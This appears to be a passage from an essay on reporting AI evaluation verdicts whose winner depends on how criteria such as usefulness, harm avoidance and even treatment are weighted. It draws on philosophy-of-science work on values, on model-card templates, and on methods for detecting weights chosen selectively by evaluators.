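At a discount rate of 3% a year, 70 years of life lost to an early death count as about 29, while 10 years of illness starting now count as between 8 and 9. The death accounts for seven times as many years as the illness before discounting, but only about 3.4 times as many after. Discounting therefore raises the share of the total burden attributed to conditions that mainly disable people and do their harm early, as many mental illnesses do. Age weights raise that share further, because these conditions mostly affect adults and older children.

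The researchers' own analysis showed that many of the conditions most sensitive to these choices were psychiatric, but they didn't qualify the headline, and many others repeated it. In 2012 they dropped both discounting and age weights, but were proud of the attention the study had brought to mental health.

Schroeder considers both choices defensible, but someone who read only the summary couldn't know that the other one would nearly halve the result. One more sentence giving both figures would have been enough. The researchers' broader claim, that earlier methods had underestimated mental illness, may well be true with either figure.

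The ranking also depends on how the researchers group conditions. In the study's 2016 ranking, which Schroeder discusses in *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers*, heart disease caused by narrowed arteries came first, with a loss of 174.6 million healthy years. Cancer was missing from the top 15 because the researchers ranked each type separately, with lung cancer 19th. All cancers together caused a loss of 213.2 million years, which would have put them first. The researchers had a good reason to separate cancers, since screening and treatment target particular types. Grouping makes more sense for road injuries, because a measure such as a speed limit prevents many kinds. But a reader who saw only the ranking could easily conclude that cancer was a minor problem.

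### Four ways to report a verdict

The table shows four ways to report the comparison between assistants A and B. In the democratic-values row, the hypothetical weights from a public survey are 45% for harm avoidance, 30% for usefulness and 25% for even treatment. The evaluator's own weights would be 50% for usefulness and 25% for each of the other two.

| Approach | What the summary would say |
|---|---|
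| State the values | A beats B by 0.013 when all three criteria count equally. |
| Democratic values | A beats B by 0.035 under the public's weights. Under the evaluator's own weights, B wins by 0.065. |
| Conditional statement | A wins if usefulness counts for less than 31.8%, and B wins if it counts for more than 40%. In between, the other two weights decide. |
| Separate results | A wins by 0.088 for people who give harm avoidance 60%, and by 0.064 for people who give even treatment 60%. B wins by 0.112 for people who give usefulness 60%. |

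Researchers are usually advised to state their values, which works when readers can see how a different choice would have changed the results. Schroeder describes a researcher who classifies non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than a lesser form of misconduct. Readers who disagree can move those cases to the other category. But he counts more than ten value choices that affected the Global Burden of Disease results, and no layperson could work out how they interact. In such cases, disclosure does little more than warn readers that the results depend on values, and it may reasonably make people trust the study less.

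A weighted sum of three scores is simple enough that readers can apply their own weights, as long as the evaluator publishes the scores. In health economics, Schroeder notes, officials who care about equality usually can't adjust a published average to reflect that concern without the data behind it.

Schroeder proposes basing the headline on democratic values, roughly those of the public or its representatives. Scientists with other values can add a clearly marked alternative analysis, perhaps in an appendix. The public's values could come from surveys or citizens' panels, after someone has removed racist values and corrected those that rest on factual mistakes. If the public is split into two camps, there may be two sets of democratic values.

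This approach lets people rely on a headline without studying the methods. It also means that competent evaluators with opposite politics should reach roughly the same result, and that a developer can't choose weights to suit its product. Schroeder would have scientific societies, rather than individual researchers, find out what the public values, so that studies in the same field use the same standards.

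But a public standard doesn't suit everyone. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health, reading that a pesticide is safe by the public's standard. She should accept that the government may allow it, but she has good reason to ask for a stricter test before using it in her own garden. A hospital choosing an assistant is in a similar position. People whose values never prevail have a stronger complaint, and Schroeder suggests giving extra weight to groups that society has excluded. He also leaves open which public should count when research matters internationally, which is a serious gap for an assistant used worldwide.

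An evaluator who reports a conditional statement doesn't have to decide whose values should count. The statement in the table is true for everyone who accepts the scores, and readers can use it without trusting the evaluator's values or following the calculation. But few people know what percentage weight they give to usefulness. If the scores are shares of test prompts, the evaluator can describe the trade-off instead. For every 100 prompts of each kind, B is useful on 30 more than A, while A avoids harm on 20 more and treats users evenly on 14 more. Most people can say which they would prefer. A government whose citizens disagree about values still can't decide which assistant to buy from a conditional statement alone.

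Readers whose position is listed will find separate results for each set of values the easiest to apply. Schroeder considers it impractical to cover every position in a large society, since that would take thousands of versions, but a web page that lets readers enter their own weights would avoid this problem. He also fears that people would rely only on research based on their own values and attribute every disagreement to values, when he thinks most such disagreements come from bad science. That risk is smaller when everyone starts from the same table of scores.

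When a verdict is robust, all four approaches produce the same winner, so the report can state it plainly. Otherwise, a conditional statement should appear next to the headline, regardless of whose weights the headline uses. The Global Burden of Disease study shows why this statement should not go in an appendix.

### The burden on evaluators who disagree

The democratic approach can require the people who write reports to put the public's values before their own. *Using Democratic Values in Science* (Schroeder 2016) describes research into whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Some liver samples contained tumours that scientists couldn't clearly classify as malignant or benign. Calling them malignant would make dioxin look more dangerous and probably lead to stricter rules. If the public worries more about overregulation than about health, a scientist with the opposite priorities would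 have to call the tumours benign, and so help bring about a policy she opposes.

Doctors do something similar, and ethicists have little sympathy for them. Suppose a dying patient wants to stay lucid even in agony. His doctor must tell him that a painkiller would cloud his mind, although she thinks he would be better off taking it. Schroeder argues that she has little ground for complaint because the decision belongs entirely to the patient. But the scientist is a citizen, so the government's decision is partly hers, and she has a right to try to influence it.

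He thinks the burden is real but probably justified. Society already restricts the political speech of judges and soldiers for the public good. Restricting scientists in this way could help everyone else make informed political choices, and it could protect trust in science.

How much of this applies to AI evaluators depends on who will use the report. An evaluator advising her own government is in the scientist's position, while one comparing products for private buyers is closer to the doctor's, because the buyers decide what to purchase. In either case, she can report a conditional result, such as that B wins when the weight is above 40%, without endorsing any weight.

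### Values that people can't write down

Disclosure and democratic weights both require someone to communicate their values to someone else. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) argues that this is impossible in practice. He imagines a pedestrian asking an expert whether she can cross the road before a truck arrives. The expert can't say yes or no without weighing the chance of a collision, and how bad it would be, against the benefit of getting across. Asking the expert to err on the side of safety doesn't help much, because he needs to know how far to err.

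Winsberg uses "values" to mean the exact strength of a person's preferences among all the possible consequences of a decision. These preferences affect nearly every choice in a study, but people often can't state them or separate them from their beliefs about what is likely to happen. He gives the example of a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa that divided drinkers into five wealth groups. With ten groups, the model could have shown whether the policy hurt the poorest tenth to the benefit of the next tenth. Whether that detail is worth including depends on how bad such a transfer would be compared with the deaths the policy would prevent, and perhaps on whether it would happen now or in 30 years. The public couldn't write a list of values detailed enough to settle every choice like this.

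AI evaluators make many similar choices before anyone sets a weight. They write the prompts, decide how a rubric scores a partial refusal, and choose which groups of users to compare when checking for equal treatment. If Winsberg is right, testing the weights covers only some of the values in an evaluation. A report should therefore say that its verdicts depend on accepting the scores as given.

Winsberg's argument is less damaging to the weights themselves, which are already numbers. Readers of a conditional statement only need to know whether they would give usefulness a weight of less than 31.8%, more than 40%, or something in between. They don't have to disclose their values or know them exactly. Winsberg accepts that approximate knowledge helps. If the expert values the pedestrian's life at 1,234 times a successful crossing and the pedestrian values it at 1,269 times, she can probably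 trust his advice. If their values are very different, she knows to ignore it.

He is more critical of reports that disclose technical choices but not the values behind them. The pedestrian learns almost nothing from hearing that the expert used one brand of speed detector and that another would have given the opposite answer. Similarly, "we used min-max scaling" is useless to most readers of an AI evaluation. They need to know that, under this scaling, the weight on even treatment is almost half the total for A, B and C.

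Winsberg suggests that scientists could instead make these decisions with the people they affect, but he doubts this would be easy. Only the scientists can explain the options, and they may not be able to do so neutrally. Someone would also have to decide who prevails when the two sides disagree.

### What AI reporting formats include

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary to accompany each AI model. It lists the languages and input types the developer tested, capability and safety scores, the metric and prompting method behind each score, and any third-party risk assessments. The paper also recommends a published procedure for challenging a developer's claims, with a named team and response deadlines.

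Their template has no overall score, so it doesn't need weights. But it has no field for a verdict's sensitivity to weights, and anyone who wants to compare two models has to combine the scores themselves. There may also be few safety scores to combine. The card they filled in for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, a small open model, has nine capability scores but only one safety score, 80.6, with no metric listed. The one for Qwen3-4B-Base has no safety scores.

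Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, go much further. They drew up a checklist from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Several of its items concern contested values:

- any weighting of scores, "or lack of weighting"
- ethical assumptions behind the choice of metrics and decision rules
- the designers' relevant political or ideological commitments
- plans and decision criteria registered in advance
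- sensitivity analyses
- notable disputes over interpretation, with evidence for the competing views
- the risk that some evaluations went unreported

An evaluator who completed the checklist thoroughly would give readers most of what they need. But it doesn't say what a sensitivity analysis should vary, so an evaluator could meet that requirement by rewording the prompts without changing the value weights.

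Most of these items are also missing from the platform that Reuel and colleagues built, which collects published information on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers left out items that rarely appear in published documents. The platform has a free-text field for how benchmark designers combine scores, but no field for results under other weights. The field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. Half of the benchmarks had less than about 11% of the documentation the platform is meant to collect.

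The platform has two features that would help with weights. It traces each score from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric, so readers can break a composite score into its components if those are public. It also has a plain-language view for non-specialists, because all the policy experts the team interviewed stressed that policymakers need clear takeaways. That view has a space for the "main caveat", where a conditional statement would fit well.

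### A reporting form

Readers who want one clear answer may read only the first line of a report, so that line has to be accurate on its own. The form below starts with a summary and then gives the details a critic would need to check it. The form assumes that each score comes from 400 prompts and that the evaluator accepts any set of weights that gives every criterion at least 10%.

| Item | Entry |
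|---|---|
| Summary | C is worst for everyone. The choice between A and B depends on how much usefulness counts. |
| Verdict | A leads B at the default weights. Not robust. |
| Scores (harm avoidance, usefulness, even treatment) | A: 0.95, 0.60, 0.80. B: 0.75, 0.90, 0.66. C: 0.70, 0.55, 0.65. |
| Default weights | Equal. Evaluator's choice, no survey. |
| Totals | A 0.783, B 0.770, C 0.633. |
| Admissible weights | At least 10% per criterion. Published before testing. |
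| Dominance | A and B both dominate C. Neither dominates the other. |
| Switching weights, others equal | Usefulness 36.2%, harm avoidance 28.6%, even treatment 26.3%. |
| Where the verdict fails | Always when usefulness counts for over 39%, never when under 33%. In between, it depends on the other weights. |
| Score error | 400 prompts per score. A's lead is 0.013, with a standard error of 0.016. |

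The cutoffs of 33% and 39% are slightly closer together than those for the whole triangle because no criterion can fall below 10%. This form of summary also avoids Ohnesorge's objection because it doesn't treat alignment as a single measured quantity.

Equal weights can sound neutral, so the report should say where the default weights came from and whether anyone asked the public. If a survey supplied the weights, the report should say who took part and how the evaluator combined their answers.

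Score error has its own line so that nobody mistakes it for the total uncertainty. Schroeder gives an example of this problem, drawn from an analysis by Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published ranges for future sea levels, such as a rise of 0.18 to 0.38 metres in one scenario. The ranges left out ice sheets sliding into the sea, which scientists couldn't yet model but which might have added more than all the other sources combined. A note mentioned the omission, but planners were still likely to use the upper figure. A margin of error on A's total similarly leaves out disagreement about the weights.

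### Detecting selective weights

An evaluator who has already seen the scores can choose weights that favour a preferred system, and Schroeder warns that readers may be unable to detect this. The evaluator can also put B ahead without changing the stated weights, by using a harmonic mean, duplicating a criterion, or applying min-max scaling with a different third assistant. An evaluation plan therefore has to fix the weights, the criteria, the scaling, the systems compared and the rule for combining scores before the evaluator sees the scores.

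The evaluator can publish this plan before testing. If the plan has to stay private at first, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can later use to check that the file hasn't changed. The checklist by Reuel and colleagues mentions this option. But the publication date doesn't prove that the evaluator hadn't already run the tests in private. To rule that out, an outside group could write the prompts and withhold them until the plan is public. An evaluator might also register five plans and mention only the one that worked, so readers need a public list of every registered plan.

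If the raw scores are public, outsiders can look for signs that a developer chose weights to favor its own model. For example, they can apply the weights from the developer's previous report to its new results. Suppose A's developer gave usefulness 50% last year and the other two criteria 25% each, but this year gives the 50% to harm avoidance instead. A now leads B by 0.06, but it would trail by 0.065 under last year's weights. The developer may have a good reason for the change, and should have to state it.

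Another sign is a range of weights that stops just short of a reversal. This happened in two of the benchmarks described earlier, *MEDEVOEVAL* and *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*. Neither case is evidence of manipulation, since any range has to end somewhere, but a pattern across many reports would be more telling. If developers choose their ranges without looking at the results, switching weights near the end of a range should fall just inside it about as often as just outside. Among 20 independent reports with switching weights that close, the probability that 18 or more would have them just outside the range by chance is about 1 in 5,000.

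Outsiders can also regroup the criteria, as anyone can do with the cancers in the Global Burden of Disease data. If splitting usefulness into accuracy and speed, or merging two kinds of harm, changes the winner when all criteria have equal weight, the evaluator should explain the original grouping. Outsiders can split a score only if the evaluator publishes results for each test item or subcategory, not just an average.

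An evaluator can reduce suspicion further by letting people with opposing interests choose the range of weights. A patients' group, a software company and a civil rights organisation could each submit weights before testing, and the report could give the verdict under each set. Someone still has to decide whom to invite, so people whose position is missing would benefit from a procedure for challenges, like the one Dhar and colleagues recommend.

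People sometimes have good reasons to change their weights after seeing the results, because they have learned what trade-offs are possible. An evaluator who does this can report the verdict under both the old and new weights and explain the change.
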